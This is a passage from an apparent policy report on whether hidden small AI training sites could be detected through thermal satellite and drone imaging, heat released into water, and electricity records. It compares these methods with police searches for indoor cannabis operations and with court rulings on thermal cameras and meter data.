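At 10 MW, an analyst who compared images from before and after a conversion would probably notice the change, because few warehouses add ten large chillers and a substation. At 1 MW, a new chiller and generator could just as well mean that a food company had installed cold storage. At 100 kW, new air conditioners are almost useless as a clue because they are so common. If owners of the 2.6 million US buildings with packaged units replace them every 20 years, 130,000 buildings get new ones each year.

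Before-and-after pictures are more useful when other evidence supplies a place and a date. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that data centers need many specialized components besides chips, so suppliers' records could help reveal hidden sites. If an invoice shows a March delivery of server cooling equipment to a warehouse, an analyst can check April images for new units on the roof. Finding them would support the invoice and might justify an inspection. If none appear, the equipment might be indoors, in storage, or forwarded to another address.

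## What thermal infrared imaging can and cannot detect

A thermal image can often show whether a warehouse's new air conditioners are running, because running equipment is usually warmer than its surroundings. An ordinary photograph can show only that they are installed. Wasil and colleagues expected infrared imaging to reveal large computing facilities even when their owners had hidden them from ordinary cameras. But a thermal camera records only a small part of the heat a site releases.

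### Surface temperature and total heat

Every surface gives off more infrared radiation as it gets warmer. A thermal sensor measures this radiation, and analysts calculate the surface temperature from it. At ordinary outdoor temperatures, a square meter of surface radiates about 6 W more for each degree Celsius it warms.

Suppose a 100 kW site has 20 m² of outdoor cooling equipment that is 15 K warmer than its surroundings. The extra radiation is

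20 m² × 15 K × 6 W = 1.8 kW

or about 2% of the site's heat. Fans blow nearly all the rest away as warm air. Thermal satellites work mainly at wavelengths that pass easily through the atmosphere, and air emits very little at those wavelengths, so the exhaust is almost invisible from above. A cooling tower can be inconspicuous for its size because most of its heat leaves in water vapor.

Thermal images of the roof above the servers don't help much in identifying a site either. If the air under a well-insulated roof is 20 K warmer than the air outside, about 5 W of heat passes through each square meter. Wind and radiation remove that heat easily, so the outer surface warms by only about 0.3 K. The roof of a heated office would look nearly the same on a winter night.

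An analyst also can't convert a temperature directly into power. Air that carries away *P* watts warms by roughly

*P* / (1,200 × *Q*)

where *Q* is the airflow in cubic meters per second. At 100 kW, an airflow of 5.6 m³ per second warms the air by 15 K, and twice that airflow warms it by 7.5 K. Two identical loads can therefore look quite different, depending on how fast the fans turn.

### The mixing rule

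A satellite records one value for each pixel, however many different surfaces the pixel contains. The effect of one warm surface is roughly

pixel's temperature rise = (warm area / pixel area) × surface's temperature rise

This is an approximation, because the sensor adds up radiation and not temperatures, but the error is small for a difference of 15 K.

The thermal pixels of Landsat, a series of American Earth-observation satellites, are 100 meters across and cover 10,000 m². The 20 m² of cooling equipment would warm one pixel by 20 / 10,000 × 15 K, or 0.03 K. A pixel 3.5 meters across covers only 12 m², so the equipment could fill it and warm it by the full 15 K. If the equipment were centered on the corner where four of these smaller pixels meet, each would contain 5 m² of it and warm by about 6 K.

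The table compares four sensors. *HeatMat* (2026), which simulates the surface temperatures of cities, gives the Landsat figures. The figures for ECOSTRESS, an instrument on the International Space Station, come from *Partial recovery of meter-scale surface weather* (2026). The HotSat figures are the European Space Agency (ESA) specifications for the first HotSat satellite, operated by the British company SatVu. MODIS is a NASA instrument for monitoring whole regions, and the table uses the 500-meter version of its data that climate researchers have reconstructed.

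| Sensor | Pixel width | Accuracy or sensitivity | Time between images | Pixel's rise from 20 m² at 15 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MODIS | 500 m | Accurate to about 1 K | 1 day or less | 0.001 K |
| Landsat | 100 m | Accurate to about 3 K | 16 days | 0.03 K |
| ECOSTRESS | 70 m | Accurate to about 1 K | About 4 days | 0.06 K |
| HotSat-1, looking straight down | 3.5 m | Sensitive to differences of just under 2 K | 2 days or more | 6–15 K |
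| HotSat-1, at its widest angle | 6.8 m | Sensitive to differences of just under 2 K | 1 day | 1.6–6.5 K |

HotSat-1 could image the same place every day only by looking as far as 45 degrees to the side, which nearly doubled the width of its pixels. At that angle, the heat signal from a 100 kW site's cooling equipment could fall below the sensor's sensitivity if the equipment straddled several pixels.

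### What this means for each site size

The next table assumes 20 m² of warm surface for every 100 kW, all of it within one Landsat or ECOSTRESS pixel.

| Site power | Warm surface | Rise in a Landsat pixel | Rise in an ECOSTRESS pixel | 3.5 m pixels it could fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 2,000 m² | 3 K | 6 K | 160 |
| 1 MW | 200 m² | 0.3 K | 0.6 K | 16 |
| 100 kW | 20 m² | 0.03 K | 0.06 K | 1 or 2 |
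| About 25 kW | 5 m² | 0.008 K | 0.015 K | Less than half of one |

The assumption favors the verifier at larger sites. The ten or so chillers at a 10 MW site might cover only about 300 m², which would warm a Landsat pixel by 0.45 K rather than 3 K.

Ordinary differences between surfaces are a bigger obstacle for Landsat than the sensor's own noise. *Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard* (2025) explains that a city pixel mixes radiation from roofs, walls, pavements, water and plants, each at a different temperature. The mix changes with the satellite's viewing angle, so the measured temperature can shift even when nothing on the ground has changed. Materials also differ in emissivity, which is how well they radiate heat. A bare metal roof radiates less than a painted one at the same temperature, so it appears cooler. A 1% error in emissivity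 changes the calculated temperature by about 0.5 K, many times the 0.03 K from a 100 kW site.

An analyst could reduce these errors by comparing a pixel with its neighbors, before and after the site opened. Suppose each comparison still varied by 1 K from image to image. As with the feeder readings, a rise would stand out if it were at least three standard errors, so the number of images needed on each side is

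*n* = 18 × (1 K / rise)²

Detecting the 0.03 K rise of a 100 kW site would take 20,000 images from before the site opened and 20,000 from after. A satellite that returned every 16 days would need almost 900 years to collect either set. A 1 MW site would require about nine years of images both before and after opening, and a 10 MW site with 300 m² of chillers would require about four. Landsat could therefore help confirm the history of a large site, but it is not a practical way to find a small one.

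### Searching with sharper images

SatVu's satellites could detect the warm equipment at a 100 kW site under good conditions. Even if the site's condensers look as ordinary as Koopmanschap and Barten expect, a 3.5-meter thermal pixel could show that they are running.

SatVu has collected only a limited number of images so far. According to eoPortal's *HotSat / SatVu*, HotSat-1 worked only from June to December 2023. SatVu launched HotSat-2 on March 30, 2026, and the World Meteorological Organization's *Satellite* page lists it as operational. Payload's *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer* reports that the company planned to launch HotSat-3 this year and eventually wants ten satellites, which could image a place up to 20 times a day.

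Each satellite image covers a small area. ESA gives HotSat-1 a capacity of 200 scenes a day, each 4.5 by 3.5 kilometers, or about 3,150 km² a day. Urban areas in the United States cover roughly 280,000 km², so one satellite would need about 90 days to image them all once if it did nothing else and the sky were always clear. Imaging all US land would take about eight years. Ten satellites could cover the urban areas in nine days, which would make repeated searches practical for a government willing to pay.

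Clouds would lengthen the search because they block infrared radiation. If clouds covered a city two-thirds of the time, a satellite that passed every two days would get a clear image about every six days on average. No infrared camera can image a roof through thick cloud, although SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), a sales page for investors, advertises monitoring "regardless of weather".

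An analyst also has to match each warm spot to a building. HotSat-1 placed 90% of points within 30 meters of their true position when analysts had not corrected the image using landmarks. In a dense city, a 30-meter error could place the warm spot on a neighboring building.

### A 700 MW mining campus in Texas

SatVu (2025) released the best-known thermal image of a computing site, a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, in December 2025. Rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards stand out, and the company could tell which parts of the campus were active. The image supports Wasil and colleagues' expectation that infrared can reveal activity at large computing facilities.

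SatVu did not name the mine. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, an article on Space.com, points out that the Riot Platforms mine, which draws 700 MW, is in Rockdale. That is 700 times the power of the 1 MW site and 7,000 times that of the 100 kW site. The image also had a known target, so it doesn't show that a blind search would find a mine of this size, though at 700 MW that seems likely.

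SatVu described the picture as showing activity in near real time, but Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that it came from HotSat-1, which stopped working in December 2023. The image was therefore about two years old when SatVu released it. SatVu's statement gives no temperatures or power estimate, so outsiders can't use it to test how well heat in the image corresponds to electricity use.

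The first images from HotSat-2 are also of large sites. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) shows two oil refineries, in Cuba and India, and a gas plant in Australia. The satellite recorded activity at the Cuban refinery two days before the government announced that the refinery had produced fuel. A useful test for smaller sites would be to photograph known 1 MW and 100 kW data centers on several nights, along with supermarkets and cold stores of similar power, and ask analysts to tell the data centers from the other buildings.

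### From warm equipment to a computer site

A sharper image makes a 100 kW site detectable but doesn't show what the site is used for. On a summer afternoon, a large share of the 2.6 million US buildings with packaged air conditioners would show warm equipment on the roof. Much larger sites are also hard to identify. A campus of AI servers with chillers and transformers similar to those at the Rockdale Bitcoin mine could look just like it.

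An image taken at midnight in winter can narrow the search, because most offices and shops have turned off their cooling and no sunlight warms the roofs. HotSat-2 crosses the equator at about noon and midnight. But heating flues and kitchen vents are also warm in winter, and the other businesses that need cooling all night would still be candidates.

If 5% of the buildings with packaged units had warm cooling equipment on a winter night, thermal imaging would flag 130,000 buildings. If it also flagged 450 secret sites of 100 kW each, about one in 290 flagged buildings would be a secret site. The 5% is a guess, but even at 0.5% the share would be only about one in 30.

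Repeated images would mostly show the verifier whether a building is active at all hours, which an electricity meter also shows. That adds little for a domestic regulator who can already read the meters, but a foreign verifier may have no other way to learn whether a particular warehouse is running its cooling at midnight in January.

### Do data centers warm the land around them?

A thermal search would be far easier if a data center warmed its whole neighborhood, since even coarse satellite images could show that. *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues, 2026) reported that land surface temperature rose by about 2 °C on average after a data center opened, and that the warming reached as far as 10 km.

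The researchers used MODIS data from 2004 to 2024 and a database of more than 11,000 data centers. They kept the 8,472 outside dense urban areas, where other activities could affect the temperature, and had 6,733 data points left after removing outliers and faulty data. For each site, they calculated

Δ = *T*₀ − (1/*k*) × (*T*₋₁ + *T*₋₂ + … + *T*₋ₖ)

*T*₀ is the seasonally corrected average temperature in the month the data center opened, and the other terms are the averages for the *k* months before. With five years of earlier data, the average rise was 2.07 °C, and rises at individual sites ranged from 0.3 to 9.1 °C. Comparison periods from one to ten years gave similar results. The average rise was still 1 °C at 4.5 km away, and an estimated 343 million people lived within the affected areas.

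The method compares each place with its own past, not with similar places where nobody built a data center, so it can't separate the heat of the servers from the effect of replacing a field with a large building and parking lots. Futurism's *Hot Commodity* reports a similar early objection from the writer Andy Masley, who argued that sunlight on the buildings could explain the result.

Some features of the result are hard to explain by server heat. Marinoni and colleagues describe sudden warming when the data centers opened, but operators usually install servers over months, so the heat should build up gradually. None of the several thousand sites cooled, although normal weather variation should have made at least a few cooler than their earlier average. The paper's term "AI hyperscalers" implies that the sites are all very large AI data centers, but they can't all be, since Synergy Research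 Group counted only 1,360 large hyperscale data centers worldwide.

A rough energy calculation supports the same conclusion. A circle with a radius of 4.5 km covers 64 km². If the ground there were 1 K warmer, it would radiate about 6 W more per square meter, or 380 MW in total. The hyperscale data centers in the Harvard-led study averaged 23 MW. Even if all of that heat went into the ground, it would supply only about 1/17 of the 380 MW, and in reality the air carries most of it away.

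A November 2026 study in *Environmental Research Letters*, led by Jiawei Jing of the Makuhari Development Corporation, tested the data heat island claim. According to Harper (2026), in *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres*, the team examined 13 years of thermal satellite images of 12 data centers built between 2011 and 2025 in Japan's largest data center hub, near Tokyo. They compared the data centers with control sites and separated day from night. Server heat should be easiest to detect at night, because sunlight dominates by day.

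| | Marinoni and colleagues | Jing's team |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 6,733 data points worldwide | 12 data centers near Tokyo |
| Comparison | Same place before opening | Control sites |
| Effect at the site | 2.07 °C warmer on average | 1.8–2.2 °C cooler by day, negligible change at night |
| Effect over several kilometers | 1 °C at 4.5 km, some warming up to 10 km | Less than 0.3 °C at night around a cluster |

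The ground cooled by day because the new roofs reflected more sunlight than the cropland and open fields they replaced. In drier and more continental climates, the team found warming at night, but it began during construction, before the servers were running. Warehouses and other commercial buildings caused the same change. The team calculated that the warming Marinoni and colleagues reported would require 6 to 43 times more heat than the data centers can release.

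Jing's study sampled only twelve data centers in one region, and darker roofs could have a different effect. Still, it has the better design for this question, and its energy calculation doesn't depend on the sample of roofs. Judge (2026), an analyst at the Uptime Institute, had similarly written in July that the heat island effect is real but that waste heat currently contributes very little to it.

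Jing's team found that in dry climates, the air within a few hundred meters of concentrated cooling vents could be up to 1 °C warmer. In August, CBS News' *Is a massive data center hub heating up a town outside London?* reported that researchers thought a very large cluster of data centers was probably warming the town of Slough. That cluster has many large facilities close together, whereas a split training run would use small sites spread far apart.

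A before-and-after comparison of ground temperatures would mostly show a verifier new roofs and pavements, and a new data center might even appear as a cool spot. Putting servers in an existing warehouse would change neither the roof nor the pavement. The dispute therefore gives no reason to expect that verifiers could find small sites in coarse thermal images, even if later research supports some warming around the largest ones.

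### Waste heat in the sea

Wasil and colleagues noted that remote monitoring could fail if heat is released into a large body of water, if sites are underground, or if computing is spread over several smaller sites. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined the first case in detail, considering a seabed cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents that draws 150 to 200 MW.

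Moving water carries the heat away, and the water warms by about

Δ*T* = *P* / (*c* × *v* × *w* × *h*)

*P* is the power and *c* is the heat needed to warm a cubic meter of water by one degree, about 4 million joules. The current flows at speed *v* across a cluster of width *w*, and the heat mixes through a layer of water of depth *h*. With 200 MW, a width of 100 meters, a layer of 10 meters and a current of 0.17 meters per second, the water warms by 0.3 °C. Sea surface temperature naturally varies by about 0.3 to 0.5 °C, and Teague and colleagues expect most coastal currents to be faster than 0.17 meters per second, which would make the rise smaller. They conclude that a satellite would probably not detect the cluster in open coastal water.

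Waste heat is easier to detect in calm water. In a lake with a current of 0.005 meters per second, 150 MW spread over a width of 300 meters would warm the full 35-meter depth by about 0.7 °C. In summer, when heat stays in the top 10 meters, the rise would be about 2.4 °C, which a thermal satellite might detect. A 1 MW site would be much harder to find, because its heat, spread over a width of 30 meters in the same calm summer water, would cause a rise of only about 0.16 °C.

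SatVu's sharper images would not close this gap. HotSat-2 records wavelengths of about 3.7 to 5 micrometers, so it lacks the two channels near 11 and 12 micrometers that analysts compare to correct for water vapor in the air when they need exact sea temperatures. The satellites with those channels have much larger pixels. An analyst could look for a warm patch without knowing its exact temperature, but if HotSat-2 is about as sensitive as HotSat-1, a rise of 0.3 °C would be too small to see.

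Older research on nuclear power plants shows that satellites can detect waste heat in water when there is enough of it. Teague and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Yu-Hwan Ahn and others, who used Landsat and American weather satellites to trace warm water from the Younggwang nuclear plant in South Korea up to 100 km from the outlet. The plant could generate about 5,900 MW of electricity, and nuclear plants typically release about twice as much heat as electricity, so roughly 12,000 MW of heat went into the sea. That is about 12,000 times the heat from a 1 MW site. The plant also discharged the water at one point on the surface, where a satellite could observe it directly.

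Underwater sites also produce sound, because their transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the local electricity supply. Teague and colleagues estimate that a microphone within about 5 to 20 km could pick up the hum of the large cluster, though ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies. An inspector would probably need sonar images of the seabed to confirm the source. Getting close enough would often mean entering another country's territorial waters.

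Construction is more likely to be detected. Teague and colleagues count about 60 ships in the world that can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the necessary power cables. These ships carry tracking transponders, and radar satellites can find ships that switch theirs off. Repairs would bring more ships, because workers can't replace a failed part without raising the whole capsule. Microsoft kept a 240 kW capsule with 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020. Fewer than 1% of the servers failed, but those stayed broken until the company raised the capsule.

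Splitting a run among many small underwater capsules would reduce the heat each gives off, but every capsule would need a cable and a visit from a crane ship. Teague and colleagues think a violator is less likely to choose underwater sites than underground ones or ordinary industrial buildings, where deliveries and repairs attract little attention. The limits of thermal imaging on land therefore matter more to a verifier than its limits at sea.

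### Aircraft and drones

Aircraft can take much sharper thermal images than satellites because they fly closer to the ground. When a typical drone camera is 100 meters above a building, each pixel covers a square about 10 cm across, so 20 m² of cooling equipment would fill about 2,000 pixels. An analyst could see which fans were running. Images taken from the side might also show warm vents in the walls, which a satellite directly overhead would miss.

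A drone could also watch a building for longer than a passing satellite can. Many refrigeration compressors switch on and off as a cold store warms and cools, while the cooling for a constant computing load should run more steadily. An hour of thermal video might help distinguish a cold store from a computing site, though several compressors cycling at different times could also look steady. The video would not show whether the servers were training a model.

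Searching a whole country this way would be slow. A small plane with a thermal camera covering a strip 150 meters wide, flying at 200 km per hour, could search 30 km² an hour. A single pass over the urban areas of the United States would take more than 9,000 flight hours. A government could afford that over its own cities, but it would probably do better to fly over addresses already under suspicion because of electricity records or chip sales. Police forces have used thermal cameras in a similar way to look for indoor cannabis farms.

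A foreign verifier would need permission to fly. The Treaty on Open Skies, in force since 2002, gives its members the right to fly over one another's territory for observation, using infrared sensors with a resolution of 50 cm. At that resolution, the cooling equipment of a 100 kW site would cover about 80 pixels. But the United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021, and China never joined, so the parties to an agreement on AI would have to negotiate these rights again.

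## Indoor cannabis policing by electricity records and thermal cameras

Police and utilities in North America have spent about three decades using electricity records and thermal cameras to look for indoor cannabis growers. The growers hang rows of powerful lamps in a small room, which uses a lot of electricity and turns almost all of it into heat, as a server room does. These cases are the longest record of how the two methods perform in practice, although most of the growers worked in houses rather than commercial buildings.

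### The power of a grow room

In *The Increasing Problem of Electrical Consumption in Indoor Marihuana Grow Operations*, Diplock and Plecas (2011) estimated growers' electricity use in British Columbia from the number of lamps police found. A typical lamp draws 1,000 watts. It runs for 18 hours a day in the first month of a crop and 12 hours a day in the next two, so it uses an average of 14 kWh a day, or about 0.6 kW. Growers who paid for their electricity had an average of 21.8 lamps, and those who stole it had 36. The provincial utility, BC Hydro, thought paying growers averaged only ten.

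| Load | Average power |
|---|---|
| American household | 1.2 kW |
| Grow room with 10 lamps | 5.8 kW |
| Grow room with 21.8 lamps | 12.5 kW |
| Grow room with 36 lamps | 21 kW |
| Smallest training site | About 25 kW |
| Next smallest training site | 100 kW |

These figures cover only the lamps and exclude fans, dehumidifiers and air conditioners. Utility bills suggest that some growers used more power. ABC News' *Utility company's proposal to rat out hidden marijuana operations to police* describes a house in Maine where the monthly bill rose from about $300 to nearly $9,000. If the price of electricity stayed the same, consumption rose about 30-fold, which would raise an average household's power draw to 36 kW.

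A 36-lamp grow room uses about as much electricity as 14 H100s. Growers who paid for their electricity used about half as much as the smallest training site, and utilities could still identify their houses. A 25 kW load is therefore large enough to find from billing records, at least in a home.

### How police learned of growers

In *Marihuana Growing Operations in British Columbia Revisited*, Plecas, Malm and Kinney (2005) reviewed 25,014 police files from 1997 to 2003. The vast majority began with complaints rather than instrument readings, usually from anonymous callers, landlords or neighbors. When police discovered a grow room themselves, they were usually there for another reason, such as serving an unrelated warrant.

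According to *Targeting Marihuana Growing Operations in British Columbia* (Diplock, Plecas and Garis, 2013), BC Hydro reported only 3% of the cases in that research, and proactive police work accounted for 6%. Proactive work produced no cases in the town of Mission or the rural Cariboo region between 2006 and 2010.

In Sacramento, California, by contrast, the City of Sacramento's *Opposition to Petition for Writ of Mandate* (2025) cites an expert report that traced nearly 97% of the city's investigations of illegal growing to utility data. The difference probably has more to do with how utilities and police used the records than with how visible the growers were. Privacy rules had discouraged BC Hydro from reporting customers who paid their bills, whereas Sacramento's police regularly asked the local utility for lists of heavy users.

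The timing of the load can be as useful as its size. Growers usually give young plants 18 hours of light a day and mature plants 12. If only the lamps were running, the load factor would be 0.75 for young plants and 0.5 for mature ones, and hourly readings would show a large load switching on and off at the same times every day.

Billing records don't show the electricity a grower takes by bypassing the meter. The utility can look for it by measuring the supply to a group of homes and subtracting their meter readings. A theft of 21 kW would add only 0.4% to the load on a feeder serving 4,000 homes, less than the ordinary losses in the wires, but it would nearly triple the load on a transformer serving ten homes. BC Hydro's *Marijuana grow-ops, safety and electrical theft* notes that growers' heavy loads can also make transformers fail early.

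Heat from a grow room can reveal it in winter by melting the snow on the roof, particularly if warm air escapes into the attic. If 16 kW reaches the underside of a 100 m² roof, or 160 W per square meter, it could melt ten centimeters of fresh snow in about six hours. That much snow weighs about 10 kg per square meter and takes 3.3 MJ per square meter to melt. Under a well-insulated roof that lets through only 5 W per square meter, it would take about eight days. A training site with ordinary air conditioners sends its heat outside through the condensers, so the snow on its roof would probably melt at closer to the slower rate.

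### British Columbia's inspections of high-use homes

British Columbia began searching electricity records more systematically in the mid-2000s. In *Eliminating Residential Marijuana Grow Operations*, Garis describes a program that began in fall 2004 in Surrey, where he was fire chief, because the number of growers had overwhelmed the courts. Teams inspected houses for electrical and fire hazards instead of gathering evidence for prosecution. According to a 2006 news report, reposted by the Media Awareness Project as *Legislation Allows Police To Look At 'Unusual' Hydro*, a pilot in Surrey helped dismantle 119 grow operations in three months.

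The province then gave municipalities better access to the data through the Legislative Assembly of British Columbia's *Safety Standards Amendment Act, 2006* (2006), which created rules for sharing residential electricity information. A regulation by the Government of British Columbia set the threshold at 93 kWh a day, averaged over one billing cycle. That is an average of 3.9 kW, which is more than three times the average American household's use and which about seven grow lamps would exceed.

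Inspectors posted a notice and could return within 48 hours. According to Electricity Forum's *NPD moves ahead with grow op bylaw*, about 1,000 homes in Surrey were subject to inspection, and the authorities needed a warrant for only four. British Columbia's Court of Appeal ruled in *Arkinstall v. Surrey* (2010) that inspecting homes without a warrant violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches.

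Many innocent households also used more than 93 kWh a day. Electricity Forum's *High power rates can mean potential grow-ops* reports that 3,986 homes in the city of Nanaimo exceeded the threshold in one month, about 12% of its 33,525 occupied dwellings. Air conditioners, swimming pools and large houses could explain the high readings.

A rough estimate suggests that few of those homes contained growers. Diplock and Plecas estimated that there were 13,206 indoor grow operations in the province in 2010, when it had about 1.7 million households. At that rate, Nanaimo would have had about 260, and roughly half would have been stealing electricity and so might not have been on the list. That leaves about 125 growers among 3,986 homes, or one in 32. A municipality would need other evidence to narrow such a list before sending inspectors.

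### How many growers escaped

Police in British Columbia found 2,113 indoor grow operations in 2010, or 16% of the estimated 13,206. The estimate comes from a formula by the economist Stephen Easton:

*T* = *B* × (1 + *v*) / (*v* − 1 − *r*)

*T* is the total number of grow operations, and *B* is the number police found. The value of a crop divided by its cost is *v*, which Diplock and Plecas set at 1.5, and *r* is the return on a legal business, which they set at 10%. The formula assumes that people keep entering the trade until the risk of being caught cancels out its extra profit. With these values,

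*T* = 2,113 × 2.5 / 0.4 = 13,206

The 16% therefore follows entirely from two assumptions about profit. Diplock and Plecas mention an earlier calculation that put *v* at 1.41, which would raise the total to about 16,400 and lower the share found to 13%. BC Hydro extrapolated its estimate of 13,500 from Easton's work, so it isn't an independent check. The formula also can't show whether a new search method works, because if police found twice as many growers, the estimated total would double too.

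There is better evidence that enforcement changed growers' behavior. About 21% of the cases police confirmed between 1997 and 2003 involved stolen electricity, but by 2010 the share was about 52%. Diplock and Plecas suggest that the inspections encouraged theft, because stolen power did not show up on growers' bills. Grow operations were also getting larger, which would have made theft more attractive anyway.

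Some growers instead moved to areas with less enforcement. Diplock and colleagues cite research that found an 82% decline in cannabis production in areas where police set up dedicated teams, and a 7% increase in neighboring areas without them. The 2006 inspection law probably had a similar effect, because not every municipality used it. A verifier of an AI agreement would face the same problem if only some countries or regions searched their electricity records.

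Aircraft searches on and around Vancouver Island also led outdoor growers to divide their crops among more, smaller sites. In the Cariboo, where police had fewer resources, the average outdoor site increased from 185 plants in the 1990s to 1,050 between 2006 and 2010. Dividing crops is the closest parallel to splitting a training run, although the growers were hiding plants from view rather than reducing their electricity use.

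### Sacramento's lists of high users

The Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD), a public utility with about 650,000 customers, began giving police lists of heavy electricity users around 2014. By 2023, police were requesting the lists roughly every three months, one zip code at a time.

Under the procedure described in the city's brief, police asked SMUD for homes that used at least 2,800 kWh in the previous month. That is an average of 3.9 kW, nearly the same as British Columbia's threshold. SMUD checked which of those homes followed a 12- or 18-hour cycle. It gave police the customers' names, addresses and monthly totals, but not the detailed readings.

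Customers who used less than 8,000 kWh usually received a letter that gave them 30 days to correct any violation. Above 8,000 kWh, an average of about 11 kW, officers generally investigated without sending a letter. They looked at the house from outside, checked public sources such as Google Maps, and applied for a search warrant if they found enough evidence.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group whose lawyers represented residents in a lawsuit against SMUD and the city, counts more than 33,000 tips from SMUD in total. EFF's *Stipulation Regarding Voluminous Evidence* (2025), a log of requests and replies, shows that one search in 2016 returned 222 addresses in four zip codes, all labeled "growing". In April 2018, a list for a single zip code had 403 addresses.

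Police repeatedly lowered the threshold, from 7,000 kWh a month in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023, according to EFF. The city said growers had adopted more efficient equipment. More efficient chips would make AI training sites harder to find in the same way. But each lower threshold also includes more ordinary homes, and one SMUD analyst admitted using 3,500 kWh in a month.

In November 2025, a judge ruled that the program violated a state law on the confidentiality of customers' electricity data. The Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026), issued in January, orders SMUD to stop giving police customer lists based on zip codes when there is no "ongoing investigation". The court rejected the residents' claim that the program violated California's constitution, along with all their claims against the city and its police chief.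 In March 2026, the residents' lawyers asked for about $2.1 million in EFF's *Motion for Attorney's Fees and Costs* (2026).

Under this judgment, police can still request records in a real investigation, but they can no longer routinely search a whole area for people they have no other reason to suspect. A verifier without leads would need that kind of search. A government that wanted to find small training sites this way would probably have to pass a law allowing it, as British Columbia did for homes.

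Maine regulators also chose to require suspicion first. Versant Power, a utility that had been receiving subpoenas for as many as 50 locations at a time, asked to report suspected growers on its own initiative and told regulators it was very successful at identifying them. According to ABC News' *Maine regulators reject utility proposal to report suspected marijuana grow operations*, the commissioners rejected the proposal in 2024, so police still need a judge-reviewed subpoena.

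### False alarms at homes and a bitcoin mine

The 97% figure from Sacramento describes how investigations started, so it doesn't measure how often the tips were right. Many tips evidently were right, because the city fined property owners nearly $100 million over two years, according to EFF's *Asian American Liberation Network v. SMUD, et al*. But SMUD also sent police to people who were not growing anything.

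Alfonso Nguyen, a college counselor who joined the lawsuit, has a spinal injury and needs an electric wheelchair and special heating and cooling equipment. Sheriff's deputies came to Nguyen's house twice. On the second visit, they said SMUD had reported high electricity use, accused Nguyen of growing cannabis and threatened an arrest.

In a second false alarm in Sacramento, SMUD analysts allegedly told investigators that one home was running four or five grow lights from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. According to EFF's article *A power utility is reporting suspected pot growers*, someone there was mining cryptocurrency. Even a regular 12-hour cycle, one of the most distinctive signs of a grow room, was not enough to identify the equipment.

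West Midlands Police in England made a similar mistake in May 2021, when they suspected a cannabis farm in an industrial unit near Birmingham. People visited at different times of day, the building had a lot of wiring and ventilation ducts, and a police drone detected a strong source of heat. When officers forced their way in, they found about 100 bitcoin-mining computers, which police said were running on stolen electricity.

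If each computer drew between 1.3 and 3.3 kW, as common mining machines of the time did, the total load was about 130 to 330 kW. The raid is good evidence that a thermal camera on a drone can detect a computing site a little larger than 100 kW. It is equally good evidence that identifying what a site is used for is hard, since every clue the police had was consistent with both cannabis and computers. Similar clues could just as easily have led an inspector looking for AI training to the same bitcoin mine.

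Sudden increases in consumption can also have innocent causes. An employee of Central Maine Power, the state's largest electric utility, told regulators about a customer whose use rose 100-fold after a flood, when temporary heaters and fans were drying out the property.

Analysts can also add their own prejudices to weak evidence. EFF quotes a SMUD analyst who found a home suspicious because it was "4k, Asian", meaning it used 4,000 kWh and the analyst thought the residents were Asian. Property owners of Asian descent received more than 85% of the city's fines. A verifier choosing among thousands of similar buildings could introduce the same kind of bias unless the selection rules are fixed in advance.

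### Court rulings on meters and thermal cameras

Courts in the United States and Canada have reached different conclusions about whether these methods count as searches. The main rulings all concern homes.

| Case | What the authorities did | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *R. v. Plant* (Canada, 1993) | Police looked up a home's electricity use on a utility's computer | Not a search, because the records revealed little about private life |
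| *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) | Federal agents scanned a home from the street with a thermal camera | A search, which normally requires a warrant |
| *R. v. Tessling* (Canada, 2004) | Police flew over a home with a thermal camera | Not a search, because the image showed only heat on the outside |
| *R. v. Gomboc* (Canada, 2010) | A utility recorded a home's pattern of electricity use for police for about five days | No violation of the resident's rights |
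| *Naperville Smart Meters Awareness v. City of Naperville* (US appeals court, 2018) | A city utility collected homes' electricity readings every 15 minutes | A search, but a reasonable one without a warrant, because the city used the data to run its grid |

The two thermal imaging cases had similar facts. In *Kyllo*, the camera showed that the garage roof and a side wall were warmer than the rest of the house and much warmer than the neighbors' homes. Five of the nine judges wanted to protect the inside of the home from any technology that the public doesn't generally use. In *Tessling*, a unanimous court gave more weight to what the camera of the time could reveal, which did not include the source of the heat. The court considered a thermal image alone too weak to justify a search warrant.

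The judges in *Gomboc* allowed the monitoring by seven votes to two, but the seven disagreed about why. Four thought the recording revealed too little about life in the home to need protection. The other three relied mainly on an Alberta regulation that let utilities share customer information with police unless the customer objected. The decision may therefore apply differently where the rules on utility data differ.

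The *Naperville* court warned that its conclusion could change if a city took readings more often or gave police easier access to them. That matters for identifying AI training, because the method Kimpson and colleagues tested needs at least two readings per second.

None of these decisions settles what police may do at a warehouse. The *Kyllo* majority distinguished homes from industrial sites, which have less protection, and the Supreme Court had already allowed officials to photograph a chemical plant from the air in *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986). American police therefore have a stronger case for scanning a warehouse without a warrant than for scanning a house. Canadian police probably have at least as much freedom with commercial buildings as they have with homes under *Plant* and *Tessling*.

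The US Supreme Court held in *See v. City of Seattle* (1967) that inspectors generally need a warrant to enter the private parts of a business if the owner refuses. The constitutional rulings restrict only a country's own authorities, so they would not prevent a foreign state from imaging American warehouses by satellite. They would, however, affect the domestic searches that a treaty verifier might have to rely on.

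In the four criminal cases, police already suspected a particular house before they examined its heat or electricity use. The agents in *Kyllo*, for example, also had informants' tips and utility bills. Thermal cameras have mostly helped police confirm a suspicion, so those cases provide little evidence of how well a camera would work for searching a whole city.

### Why commercial buildings are harder to search

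Searches for growers worked as well as they did because most homes use little electricity. A training site drawing 25 kW in a house would use 600 kWh a day, more than six times British Columbia's threshold, and would be near the top of any list of high users.

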